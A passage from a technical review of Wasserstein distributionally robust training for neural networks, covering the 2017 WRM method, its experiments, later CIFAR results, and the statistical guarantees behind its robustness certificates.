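ReLU units fall outside the theory because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite $L$ exists. With a single unit as the loss, $\ell(z) = \max(0, z)$, $\gamma = 10$ and an example at $z_0 = -0.025$, the loss is flat around the starting point, so gradient ascent never moves. But moving to 0.075 would raise the loss to 0.075 with a penalty of $10 \times 0.1^2/2 = 0.05$, a net gain of 0.025. Raising the penalty does not help, because at $\gamma = 1000$ gradient ascent misses a similar gain for an example at $-0.00025$.

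The exponential linear unit, or ELU, also leaves positive values unchanged, but it replaces a negative value $z$ with $e^z - 1$. The slopes on the two sides now match at zero, and the slope never changes faster than 1 per unit of input, so $L = 1$. At $-0.025$ the slope is about 0.975, and with $\gamma = 10$ gradient ascent reaches the peak at 0.075. A whole network of ELUs has a finite smoothness constant as long as its weights are bounded, but that constant can grow quickly with the size of the weights and the number of layers, so a given penalty may not exceed it. Sigmoid units, an older smooth type, would also work.

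Building on a proof by Katz and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues showed that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard when each input coordinate has a lower and an upper limit. A polynomial-time method for this problem could also be used to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical conditions can all hold at once, in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no such method finds the worst perturbation for every ReLU network. NP-hardness does not give a more specific bound on the search time, and it concerns the hardest networks, which trained ones may not resemble. The lemma is about a hard budget. Sinha and colleagues also cite it for the penalised search, but they give no separate proof for that case.

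The choice of cost matters as much as the choice of unit. Much of the literature on adversarial examples limits the largest change to any pixel, the ∞-norm, so its square is a natural cost, but it ignores smaller changes to other pixels. Suppose an image has two pixels and the adversary has changed the first by 0.1. The cost is 0.01, and it stays at 0.01 as long as the second pixel changes by no more than 0.1 in either direction. Within that range, the penalty adds no downward curvature along the second pixel, however large $\gamma$ is, so it cannot flatten a bump in the loss in that direction.

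For this cost, Sinha and colleagues proposed a heuristic that the convergence theorem does not cover. Each round takes an uphill step on the loss alone, then caps all the pixel changes at a common limit, computed from the penalty after sorting the changes by size. Projected gradient descent with a hard per-pixel budget is similar, but its cap is fixed in advance.

Cheng and colleagues point out two limits of the 2017 method. Below the threshold, the inner problem may have several maxima and be hard to solve. The method also moves only the training examples, so perturbing a new image requires a new search. Their alternative drops the inner loop and updates the parameters and the moved examples together, with one gradient step each. They also train a second neural network to imitate the moves so that it can perturb unseen images. They tried this network on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

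Cheng and colleagues proved that their method brings the gradient below a tolerance $\eta$ in a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$, for any penalty. (Theorem 2 implies $1/\eta^4$, but it allows for the noise of sampling one example at a time, which they leave out.) When the penalty is below the threshold for strong concavity, however, the proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This requires the squared gradient of the inner objective to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap between the objective and its maximum. The objective need not be concave, but any point where its gradient is zero must be a global maximum. The ReLU example violates the condition at its starting point, where the gradient is zero but the objective is 0.025 below its maximum. The theorem therefore has to assume this property for low penalties, whereas strong concavity guarantees it for high ones.

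### The 2017 experiments

Sinha and colleagues call their transport-penalty models WRM. They used 15 inner steps per example, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

Their first test used artificial two-dimensional data. They drew points from a standard normal distribution, labelled them by whether their distance from the origin exceeded $\sqrt{2}$, and removed those near the circle of that radius to leave a wide gap between the classes. About 70% of the remaining points lay inside the circle. They then trained tiny networks, with hidden layers of four and two units, using ordinary training, the fast gradient method with a Euclidean budget, and WRM with a penalty of 2 (4 in the units used here). To make the comparison fair, they set the squared budget of the fast gradient method equal to WRM's achieved radius.

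Most of the data lies inside the circle, so an adversary can do the most damage by pushing inner points outwards, and a robust boundary should lie farther out. WRM moved the boundary outwards more than the other two methods did. The boundary was nearly symmetric around the origin with ELUs, for which this penalty made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, but lopsided with ReLUs. These results fit the theory, but the evidence consists of plots of a few very small networks.

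The MNIST experiment used a convolutional network with ELUs to compare WRM with ordinary training and three hard-budget methods: the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and projected gradient descent. WRM's penalty was about 0.37 (0.74 here), at which the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. The three hard-budget methods again used Euclidean budgets matched to the radius WRM achieved. All five networks classified at least 99% of the clean test images correctly, so robust training at this level reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, if at all.

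All the adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one under projected gradient attacks, and WRM made the fewest. This held whether the attacks limited the Euclidean size of the change or the change to each pixel, although WRM was trained only against Euclidean changes. Under a penalised adversary, the achieved radius on test images differed by orders of magnitude between training methods and was smallest for WRM. At a given penalty, a small radius means small gradients near the data.

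Small gradients are ambiguous evidence of robustness, because the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke also left attackers without useful gradients even though adversarial examples still existed. For WRM, this ambiguity disappears wherever the inner problem is strongly concave, because gradient ascent then finds the true maximum of the penalised problem. Elsewhere, the result depends on the attack's strength, and an attack with 15 gradient steps is fairly weak by later standards.

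To see how each network fails, Sinha and colleagues took an image of an 8 and lowered the attacker's penalty until each network misclassified it. The network trained with the iterated fast gradient method classified it as a 2, the one trained with projected gradient descent as a 0, and the other three as a 3. The researchers judged by eye that, across several digits, the altered images for WRM tended to look like the digit the network predicted.

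The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. Halving the training penalty, which strengthens the adversary, made the differences between methods less clear. WRM matched methods trained against per-pixel changes when training allowed only small perturbations. When training allowed large ones, WRM did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks, but worse under large attacks, especially those with a per-pixel limit. Part of that gap may come from the choice of transport cost, since only the other methods were trained against per-pixel attacks.

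The last experiment used reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. In the cart-pole task, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and an episode ends when the pole tips too far, the cart moves too far, or 400 steps have passed. Sinha and colleagues used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. During training, their adversary shifted each new state towards lower reward, with a penalty on the distance shifted. They then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and multiplying or dividing gravity by 5, and ran 1,000 trials in each setting.

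| Environment | Mean steps, ordinary training | Mean steps, robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Light pole, long pole or weak gravity | 400.0 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The standard errors are below 5 steps, so the gains in the three harder settings are far larger than chance would explain. These settings also test a natural kind of shift, since training never varied mass, length or gravity. The robust program also learned faster in the original environment, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the perturbations may have led it to explore more.

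The only comparison is with ordinary training. The researchers left out hard-budget methods because the achieved radius changes with the program's behaviour, so there is no obvious budget to match. The convergence theory does not quite apply, because the reward $e^{-|\beta|}$, where $\beta$ is the pole's angle, has a sharp peak at $\beta = 0$. When the pole is upright, the adversary can do equally well by tipping it left or right, however large the penalty is.

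### Results on larger image sets

MNIST is an easy data set, and later researchers have mostly tested Wasserstein training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. They have also changed the method, partly to regain control of the radius.

One such variant is UDR, which Bui and colleagues introduced in 2022. It adjusts the penalty during training, raising it when the average distance moved exceeds a target and lowering it when it falls short. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues compared UDR with standard hard-budget training on ResNet-18, a common image network. They trained the networks for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

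UDR and hard-budget training both showed robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images peaks and then declines as training continues. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 53.2% to 46.6% for UDR and from 52.9% to 45.2% for hard-budget training. On CIFAR-100, both fell from about 29% to 22%. The drop over the second half of training was much larger than the difference between the two methods.

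Liu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to sampling error, since a limited training set differs from the distribution it was drawn from. In their method, SR-WDRO, the adversary moves the examples and may then also shift weight towards those with the highest loss, within a limit set by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. On CIFAR-10, the final accuracy under attack rose to 48.6%, and the drop from the peak shrank from 6.6 points to 3.4. Under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks, final accuracy was 41.6% for hard-budget training, 42.8% for UDR and 44.1% for SR-WDRO.

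These gains are modest. SR-WDRO's peak accuracy under the 10-step attack was 52.0%, below UDR's, so stopping UDR at its peak would have given the more accurate network against that attack. SR-WDRO was also slightly less accurate on clean images, at 83.3% against 84.8% for hard-budget training, and each epoch took 13% longer. All of the attacks had a hard budget, which the standard method trains for, so the comparison does not test the networks against an adversary that can distribute its budget unevenly.

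Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, had already built an attack of that uneven kind. Two years later, Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a training method. A fixed penalty may be far from the best one for the radius one wants, so they prescribe the radius and approximate the worst-case loss. In their version, the radius $\delta$ is the root mean square, over all images, of the largest pixel change. For small $\delta$,

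$$V(\delta) \approx V(0) + \delta\,\Upsilon, \qquad \Upsilon = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The matching attack changes every pixel of an image by the same amount, and that amount is proportional to the size of the image's own gradient. Like the penalised adversary, it moves examples farther where the loss is steeper. The approximation requires only that the loss have a bounded slope, not a smooth gradient. But its error vanishes only as the radius shrinks, so it provides an attack and no upper bound.

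Bai and colleagues took five networks that were already robust to hard-budget attacks and fine-tuned them with the method for at most 20 epochs on the original CIFAR-10 images. One was the first network trained with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. Its accuracy under attack rose from 43.0% to 50.5% with a distributional budget of 8/255, and from 57.1% to 60.0% with a hard budget of the same size. Its clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.7%.

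Across the five networks, the best settings raised accuracy under the distributional attack by 1.2 to 9.7 points. Hard-budget accuracy improved for the two networks trained only on the original CIFAR-10 data, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three trained on extra or synthetic images. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1 to 3.6 points for all five. Bai and colleagues did not expect to improve every network, least of all those trained on huge synthetic sets.

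The distributional figures are probably too high, because they come from a 2023 attack that others have since beaten. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of budget, also 8/255. The 2023 attack reduced the network's accuracy from 84.6% to 46.7%. Le and colleagues then used that attack only to propose several places each image could move to. They pulled successful moves back to just past the point where the network errs, and used linear programming to choose which images to move and where. This reduced accuracy to 31.4%, or to 25.2% with their own search for nearby errors.

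The improvement comes from using the budget where a small perturbation is enough to cause an error, as in the earlier example with four correctly classified points. Since a weak attack can only overstate robustness, the accuracies Bai and colleagues report are upper limits, and the gains from fine-tuning could be larger or smaller under the stronger attack.

Le and colleagues also proved that the training objective can be lower for a less accurate network. Transport-penalty training usually minimises cross-entropy, whereas users care about errors. Suppose there are ten classes, every example has the same label, and two networks each give the same output for every input. The first gives the correct label a probability of 11% and each of the others 9.9%, so it is always right, but its cross-entropy is 2.2. The second gives the correct label 49% and a wrong one 51%, so it is always wrong, but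 its cross-entropy is only 0.71. Perturbing the inputs changes neither network's output, so the worst-case loss is also lower for the second network.

The theorem covers every positive radius and many common losses. In some pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks, the network with the lower cross-entropy under the attacks tested had the higher error rate. Comparing two networks by worst-case loss therefore cannot settle which makes fewer mistakes under attack, though these reversals do not show that lowering the worst-case cross-entropy usually raises the error rate.

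## What does the certificate state, and does it hold beyond the sample?

The certificate is an upper bound, obtained by duality, on the average loss for all distributions near any chosen centre. In practice, the bound can only be computed when centred on a finite sample, but users care about the distribution that the sample came from, and extending the bound to that distribution is a statistical problem.

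### Theorem 3

Suppose that the examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ come independently from $P_0$ and that the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value. In Theorem 3, Sinha and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_{P:\, W(P, P_0) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i) + \epsilon_n(t).$$

The left side is the worst average loss over all distributions within radius $\rho$ of the true distribution, not of the sample. The first two terms on the right can be computed from the sample alone. The third is a statistical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The confidence level depends on $t$, and a $t$ of about 4.6 gives 99%.

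The bound holds for all parameter settings $\theta$ and all radii at once. It has to cover every $\theta$ because training fits $\theta$ to the sample, and a bound for one $\theta$ chosen in advance would not apply to the trained network.

Weak duality, applied to $P_0$ itself, gives the upper bound $\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta; Z)]$. The proof then has to replace the expected surrogate under $P_0$ with its average over the sample. The surrogate lies between the loss at the example and the largest loss anywhere, so it also stays between $-M$ and $M$. For a single $\theta$, its average over $n$ independent examples is therefore close to its expected value with high probability.

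The proof covers every $\theta$ by comparing networks. If the losses of two networks differ by at most $u$ at every $z$, then so do their surrogates, because the transport penalty is the same for both. The family of surrogates is therefore no richer than the family of losses. The adversary's choice among infinitely many distributions adds nothing to the statistical error, so robust training has the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate as ordinary training.

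Sinha and colleagues state the theorem for all penalties at once, but their proof treats a single penalty $\gamma$. The gap doesn't matter if $\gamma$ is fixed before anyone sees the data, and a 2026 result described below covers all penalties.

### Computing the certificate

The sample part of the bound takes one pass over the data:

1. Fix the trained network and a penalty $\gamma$ large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave.
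2. From each example $Z_i$, run gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty until the gradient is close to zero. Call the end point $T(Z_i)$.
3. Record the loss at $T(Z_i)$ and the transport cost of the move.
4. Average the costs to get the achieved radius $\hat\rho$, and average the loss minus $\gamma$ times the cost to get the average surrogate.
5. For any radius $\rho$ of interest, add $\gamma\rho$ to the average surrogate, and then add the statistical error.

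Gradient ascent stops slightly short of the peak, so the computed surrogate is too small and the upper bound needs a correction. When the inner objective is strongly concave, the shortfall is at most $\|g\|^2/(2(\gamma - L))$, where $g$ is the objective's gradient at the stopping point. With $\gamma - L = 1$ and a gradient of length 0.01, the correction is 0.00005.

At the achieved radius, the penalty terms cancel:

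$$\gamma\hat\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta; T(Z_i)) = \sup_{P:\, W(P, \hat P_n) \le \hat\rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)],$$

where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution that gives each of the $n$ examples equal weight. The average loss on the moved examples is therefore exactly the worst case over a whole ball around the sample.

### Tight at one radius, loose at the others

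For a fixed $\gamma$, the sample part of the certificate is the straight line of slope $\gamma$ described earlier, which touches the curve of exact worst-case losses at the achieved radius. Elsewhere the line generally lies above the curve, and the gap grows with the distance from that radius.

In the earlier quadratic example, the penalty $\gamma = 3$ gives the line $0.75 + 3\rho$ and $\gamma = 2$ gives $1 + 2\rho$:

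| Radius $\rho$ | Exact worst-case loss | Certificate, $\gamma = 3$ | Certificate, $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 5 |

The line for $\gamma = 3$ is exact at $\rho = 0.125$ and becomes loose at larger radii. At $\rho = 0.5$ it gives 2.25 where the true value is 2, which is 12.5% too high, and at $\rho = 2$ it is 50% too high. It is also loose at very small radii. At $\rho = 0$ it gives 0.75, although the clean loss is 0.5.

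One can repeat the computation with several penalties and use the lowest line at each radius. However, only small penalties are tight at large radii, and a small penalty may leave the inner problem with several local maxima. Each line also rises with the radius until it is no longer useful. For example, if the loss cannot exceed 1, the average surrogate is 0.1 and $\gamma = 3$, the certificate reaches 1 at $\rho = 0.3$ and is uninformative at larger radii.

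### The size of the statistical error

Sinha and colleagues bound $\epsilon_n(t)$ using covering numbers. The covering number of a family of losses at scale $u$ is the smallest number of functions such that every loss in the family is within $u$ of one of them at every $z$. These functions replace an infinite family with a finite list, and the statistical error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the list's length.

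For a network with $d$ parameters, a list at scale $u$ needs roughly $(1/u)^d$ entries, so the logarithm is proportional to $d$. Corollary 1 of the 2017 paper accordingly gives

$$\epsilon_n(t) = b_1\sqrt{\frac{dA}{n}} + b_2 A\sqrt{\frac{t}{n}}.$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are unspecified numerical constants. $A$ is a bound on the loss, equal to the diameter of the parameter set times the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters, plus the largest loss of one reference network. (The general formula in Theorem 3 also multiplies the covering term by $\gamma$. The comparison of surrogates above needs no such factor.)

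With a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4.1. If the loss cannot exceed 1, a bound of 4.1 is vacuous, even before including the constants and $A$. Reducing $\sqrt{d/n}$ to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too large for practical use where security is critical, and that covering numbers can become prohibitively large for deep networks. They argue that such guarantees still give insight into how a method behaves given enough data, and note that most theoretical guarantees for deep learning had the same problem. They suggest that complexity measures based on margins, which measure how clearly a network separates the right answer from the others, might give better bounds.

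A network can do well on new data even when its bound is vacuous, as the MNIST networks did on the test images. The worst-case argument covers every network in the family, including those that memorise their training data, and training may never produce one of these.

### The plots of certificate against test loss

Sinha and colleagues compared the certificate with the worst-case loss on test data in two plots, one for the artificial two-dimensional data and one for MNIST. They computed the certificate from the training sample at the training penalty. For the test loss, they ran the penalised adversary on the test set at many penalties. Each penalty gave one achieved radius and the worst-case loss at that radius, and these points form the test curve.

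They report that on the artificial data the certificate was almost tight near the radius achieved in training and remained a valid bound at other radii. They also report that the MNIST certificate bounded the worst-case test loss. But both plots leave out the error term $\epsilon_n(t)$, and without it no theorem guarantees that a line computed on training data lies above a curve computed on test data. The line did lie above the curve, which is evidence that the surrogate averages on the two sets were close for these networks and suggests that the true statistical error was far below its theoretical bound.

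The omission matters much more for the image plot than for the artificial-data plot. The network for the artificial data has fewer than 30 parameters, so a few thousand examples bring $\sqrt{d/n}$ below 0.1. For an image network with more parameters than training images, adding the omitted term would raise the whole line by more than 1, ignoring constant factors.

An appendix repeats the MNIST plot with half the training penalty. At that penalty the inner problem is no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the data, so the plotted line is not a proved bound even for the sample. In a related experiment, Sinha and colleagues held the test adversary fixed and varied the training penalty. Networks tested against a stronger adversary than the one used in training got worse only gradually, as a linear bound would suggest. Lowering the training penalty brought diminishing gains.

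### Certifying on data held out from training

Since duality holds for any centre, one can also centre the ball on the test set. For test examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ with equal weight, forming the distribution $\hat P_{\text{test}}$, Sinha and colleagues give the chain

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sup_{z:\, c(z, Z_i) \le \rho} \ell(\theta; z) \;\le \sup_{P:\, W(P, \hat P_{\text{test}}) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta; Z)] \;\le\; \gamma\rho + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \phi_\gamma(\theta; Z_i).$$

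The leftmost quantity is the average loss under a hard budget that lets each example move at a transport cost of up to $\rho$. The average cost of such moves is then also at most $\rho$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. The chain has no error term and holds with certainty for every $\gamma$ and $\rho$, even if someone picks them after looking at the test data. Sinha and colleagues suggest also applying it to examples labeled only by the network's predictions, to see how sensitive those predictions are.

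The chain covers the neighbourhood of one sample. With labels fixed, the ball contains only distributions with the sample's label proportions, so the population distribution $P_0$ usually lies outside it. For example, if 9.8% of the test digits are 0s and the true share is 10%, no ball of finite radius contains $P_0$.

Fresh data can also support a claim about the population, provided that the network and $\gamma$ are fixed before anyone looks at the data. The surrogates of the $n$ fresh examples are then independent random numbers with a common expected value, and nobody has selected the network to make them small. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, so does the surrogate, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, applies directly. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the average surrogate under $P_0$ exceeds the average on the fresh sample by no more than

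$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and 99% confidence, this is about 0.015. It doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because there is only one network. The certificate is $\gamma\rho$ plus the fresh average plus 0.015. It holds for every radius $\rho$ at once, because $\gamma\rho$ is not random.

To pick the best of 20 penalties afterwards, one replaces $\delta$ by $\delta/20$, which raises the error only slightly, to just under 0.02. The loss must be bounded, and cross-entropy is not. One minus the probability that the network assigns to the correct label is a smooth alternative with values between 0 and 1. For a loss that ranges from 0 to 5, the error is five times as large.

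Certifying a network on its own training data still requires Theorem 3. With 10,000 examples held out from training, the simpler method gives a usable certificate for a network of any size.

### Does the adversary travel as far on new data?

The achieved radius is also an average over a sample, and for the same penalty it would differ somewhat on the whole population. In the quadratic example with $\gamma = 3$, the radius is one eighth of the data's mean square. If the population's mean square is 1 but the sample's is 1.1, the sample gives a radius of 0.1375 instead of 0.125.

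Theorem 4 limits this difference for all parameter settings at once. Let $\rho_0(\theta)$ be the achieved radius on the population and $\hat\rho(\theta)$ the one on the sample. With probability at least $1 - e^{-t}$,

$$\sup_\theta |\hat\rho(\theta) - \rho_0(\theta)| \le 4B\sqrt{\frac{t + \log N(\Theta, r)}{n}},$$

where $N(\Theta, r)$ is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover the parameter set $\Theta$. The theorem requires bounded data, the smoothness conditions of the training theory, and a limit on how steeply either the transport cost or the loss can rise. $B$ comes from that last condition. For a loss between 0 and $M$ with a bounded slope, it is $M/\gamma$.

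The proof uses the earlier bound on how far each peak moves when $\theta$ changes, which makes the achieved radius vary smoothly with $\theta$. It is therefore enough to apply Hoeffding's inequality at each point of a finite grid of parameter settings and use smoothness to cover the settings in between. The grid spacing $r$ is proportional to $\gamma - L$, so a penalty just above the threshold requires a very fine grid. For $d$ parameters, $\log N(\Theta, r)$ is again proportional to $d$, so the bound is as vacuous for large networks as the bound in Theorem 3.

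For one network evaluated on fresh data, the bound on the gap between the two radii again doesn't depend on the number of parameters. If the loss is between 0 and 1, moving an example can raise it by at most 1, so the adversary never makes a move whose transport cost exceeds $1/\gamma$. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the two radii differ by at most about $0.016/\gamma$, with 99% confidence.

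Sinha and colleagues also conclude that, on the population, the achieved radius is zero only if the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is zero for almost every example. With enough data, the certificate's radius is therefore positive unless the network ignores its input, so the guarantee also covers distributions other than the undisturbed one.

### Exact bounds for a prescribed radius

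Later theorists have mostly studied the original problem, in which the radius is prescribed. Lee and Raginsky, who worked on it at the same time as Sinha and colleagues, proved guarantees for the model that minimises the worst-case loss on the sample. They also gave bounds for domain adaptation, where a model is trained on one source of data and used on another. Their theory needs no fixed penalty and covers general classes of models, but Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick write in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* that its guarantees degenerate as the radius goes to zero. This is odd because the problem at radius zero is ordinary training.

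Another line of work tries to remove the error term, so that, with high probability, the worst-case loss on the sample at radius $\rho$ is at least the average loss on the population. One way to do this is to make the ball large enough to contain $P_0$. But the distance between a sample and its source shrinks only like $n^{-1/k}$, where $k$ is the dimension of the data. For images with 784 pixels, this factor is 0.988 at $n = 10{,}000$, so 10,000 examples bring the sample hardly any closer to its source than a single example does.

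Azizian and colleagues showed in 2023 that the ball can be much smaller. They start from the fact that an error in the average surrogate is interchangeable with a loss of radius. If the average is off by $e$, then

$$\gamma\rho + (\text{average} - e) = \gamma\Big(\rho - \frac{e}{\gamma}\Big) + \text{average},$$

so the certificate computed for radius $\rho$ is still valid for the slightly smaller radius $\rho - e/\gamma$. In the fresh-data example, an error of 0.015 at $\gamma = 3$ is worth 0.005 of radius.

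When the radius is fixed in advance, the best $\gamma$ depends on the model and the sample, and the exchange becomes very unfavorable if that $\gamma$ is close to zero. The main step in the proof is showing that this $\gamma$ stays away from zero. The critical radius is the smallest radius at which, for some model in the class, the adversary can move all the data to where the loss is highest, so that the best $\gamma$ is zero. The theorem applies only to radii well below the critical one.

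In units of transport cost, the theorem implies that the worst-case loss on the sample at radius $\rho$ is at least the average loss on every distribution within

$$\rho - r_n\sqrt{\rho}$$

of the population, where $r_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. If $r_n$ were 0.01, a radius of 0.25 on the sample would protect a radius of 0.245 around the population. Azizian and colleagues also proved a matching bound in the other direction, with the sign of the correction reversed. The sample value is therefore not much too pessimistic either.

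Azizian and colleagues dropped the error term, but their conditions are strict. The data must fill a bounded convex region, the cost must be the squared Euclidean distance, and the losses must be twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. Networks with smooth units and bounded weights meet the condition on derivatives, but ReLU networks do not. The full theorem also restricts how the losses behave near their maxima, which the paper verifies for linear and logistic regression but not for neural networks. Without that restriction, the same bounds are proved only for radii below an unspecified constant. The theorem does not cover an infinite cost for changing a label.

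Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, removed most of these conditions. They require only that the losses be continuous, which allows ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values. The transport cost can be any continuous function, and the data need not form a convex set. If $n$ is large enough and $\rho$ exceeds $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the worst-case loss on the sample is at least the ordinary population loss for every model in the class.

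Deep networks with bounded inputs and bounded weights satisfy nearly all of the remaining assumptions, but the cost of changing a label must be finite, which again excludes the fixed-label adversary of the 2017 experiments. The critical radius must also be positive, so the family of networks must exclude any network whose last layer is all zeros. Such a network gives every class the same probability, so its loss is constant and every data point already maximizes it.

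The constant $\alpha$ again depends on the size of the network. Its leading part is 48 times the largest loss times an entropy integral, which summarizes the covering numbers at all scales and is proportional to the square root of the number of parameters. Suppose the largest loss is 1 and the integral equals the square root of a million, and ignore the other terms, which only add to $\alpha$. With 60,000 examples, the radius would then have to exceed 196, which is half the transport cost of turning an MNIST image from all black to all white. The factor $\sqrt{d/n}$ is now in the radius instead of the error term, and it weakens the guarantee just as much.

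The other terms involve a lower bound on the best $\gamma$. Le and Malick prove that this bound is positive but can estimate it only for linear models. Even for logistic regression, their estimate depends exponentially on the product of the data's diameter and the largest squared norm of the parameters. If that product is 10, the lower bound is about 176,000 times smaller than the smallest squared norm allowed for the parameters. They suggest that considering only the few solutions that training selects might give tighter constants.

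### Results for the penalised problem and for other costs

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) returned to the fixed-penalty form in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*. They proved that the certificate is exact at the achieved radius for any continuous loss on a closed and bounded data space. Their result drops the smoothness condition and allows the inner problem to have several global maxima. ReLU networks therefore have tight certificates in principle, though computing one still requires finding a global maximum for every example.

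They also showed that, in the units used here, if the loss rises by at most $G$ per unit of distance, the average robust surrogate exceeds the ordinary average loss by at most $G^2/(2\gamma)$. With $G = 1$ and $\gamma = 3$, this bound is one sixth.

Their main theorem on the penalised problem compares a trained ReLU network with the best function in a class of smooth functions, so it also counts the error that arises when no network in use can represent that function. It assumes that the data are bounded and that the product of the network's layer norms is limited. For $k$ input variables and smoothness level $s$ (roughly, how many derivatives the functions have), the excess in average surrogate shrinks like $n^{-s/(2k + 3s)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With 10 inputs and $s = 1$ this is $n^{-1/23}$, so halving the excess takes about 8 million times as much data. The theorem shows that the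 excess goes to zero as the sample grows, but the rate is too slow to be useful for images, which have far more inputs.

A result in the same paper also shows why limiting the weights does little to reduce the bound on the covering numbers. For ReLU networks with $D$ layers of width $w$, the logarithm of the covering number is at most proportional to $w^2 D$, roughly the number of parameters. The bound depends on the limit on the norms only through a further logarithm, so halving that limit tightens the bound only slightly.

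*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) comes closest to the setting of the 2017 paper. It allows an infinite cost for changing a label. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum and have a bounded slope in the input, but its gradient need not be smooth. Networks with ReLU units, bounded inputs and bounded weights fit these conditions, given a bounded loss. The paper also covers costs that are zero up to a certain distance and then rise, so the adversary is penalized only for moving outside a small ball around the example. A hard budget is the special case in which the cost outside the ball is infinite.

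They prove that the smallest achievable worst-case loss on the sample is close to the one on the population, and that the model trained on the sample is nearly optimal for the population. Their proof bounds the difference between the sample and population worst-case losses for every model and every penalty at once, as a certificate requires. This bound also supplies the step missing from the proof of Theorem 3. With a quadratic cost, allowing for all penalties enlarges the covering number only about as much as two extra parameters would.

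The bound does not depend on the radius, so it stays useful when the radius is small but fixed, as in adversarial training. Birrell and Shen contrast this with an earlier theorem whose error term contains a factor that grows without limit as the radius shrinks. They prove a similar result for classification with adversaries that also shift weight towards the hardest examples. This combination had improved robustness in experiments.

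The statistical error still comes from covering numbers. It is 24 times an entropy integral divided by $\sqrt{n}$, plus a small term for the confidence level. If the integral is again about the square root of the number of parameters, the error for a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training examples is nearly 100, although the loss cannot exceed 1. With 10,000 examples not used in training, the error for the same network is 0.015.

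## Why does the certificate bound an average, and what does it say about one input?

The radius limits the average transport cost of an attack, so the adversary can move a few inputs far if it moves the rest little or not at all. With 100 inputs and a radius of 0.005 in units of transport cost, the average squared distance can be at most 0.01, so the squared distances can add up to 1. The adversary can move every input by 0.1, or it can move one input by 1 and leave the other 99 alone. A hard budget of 0.1 per input allows only the first attack.

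With more data, the adversary can move a single input farther. With 10,000 inputs and the same radius, the squared distances may add up to 100, so one input can move by 10 if the others stay fixed. Sinha and colleagues give the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image as 9.21, so a move of 10 is enough to erase a typical digit. In a continuous population, the adversary can move inputs any distance, provided it moves a small enough share of them.

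### How much uneven spending matters

Bai and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks. Under a hard budget of 8/255 per pixel, the networks' average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.7%. When the attack could spread the same budget unevenly over the test images, accuracy fell to 45.5%. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, it fell from 75.8% to 61.7%. An uneven attack moves images near the decision boundary only slightly and uses the rest of the budget on images farther away. In Bai and colleagues' later study of five networks, the uneven attack lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points more than the hard-budget attack did. The true gap may be larger, since Le and colleagues have found stronger distributional attacks.

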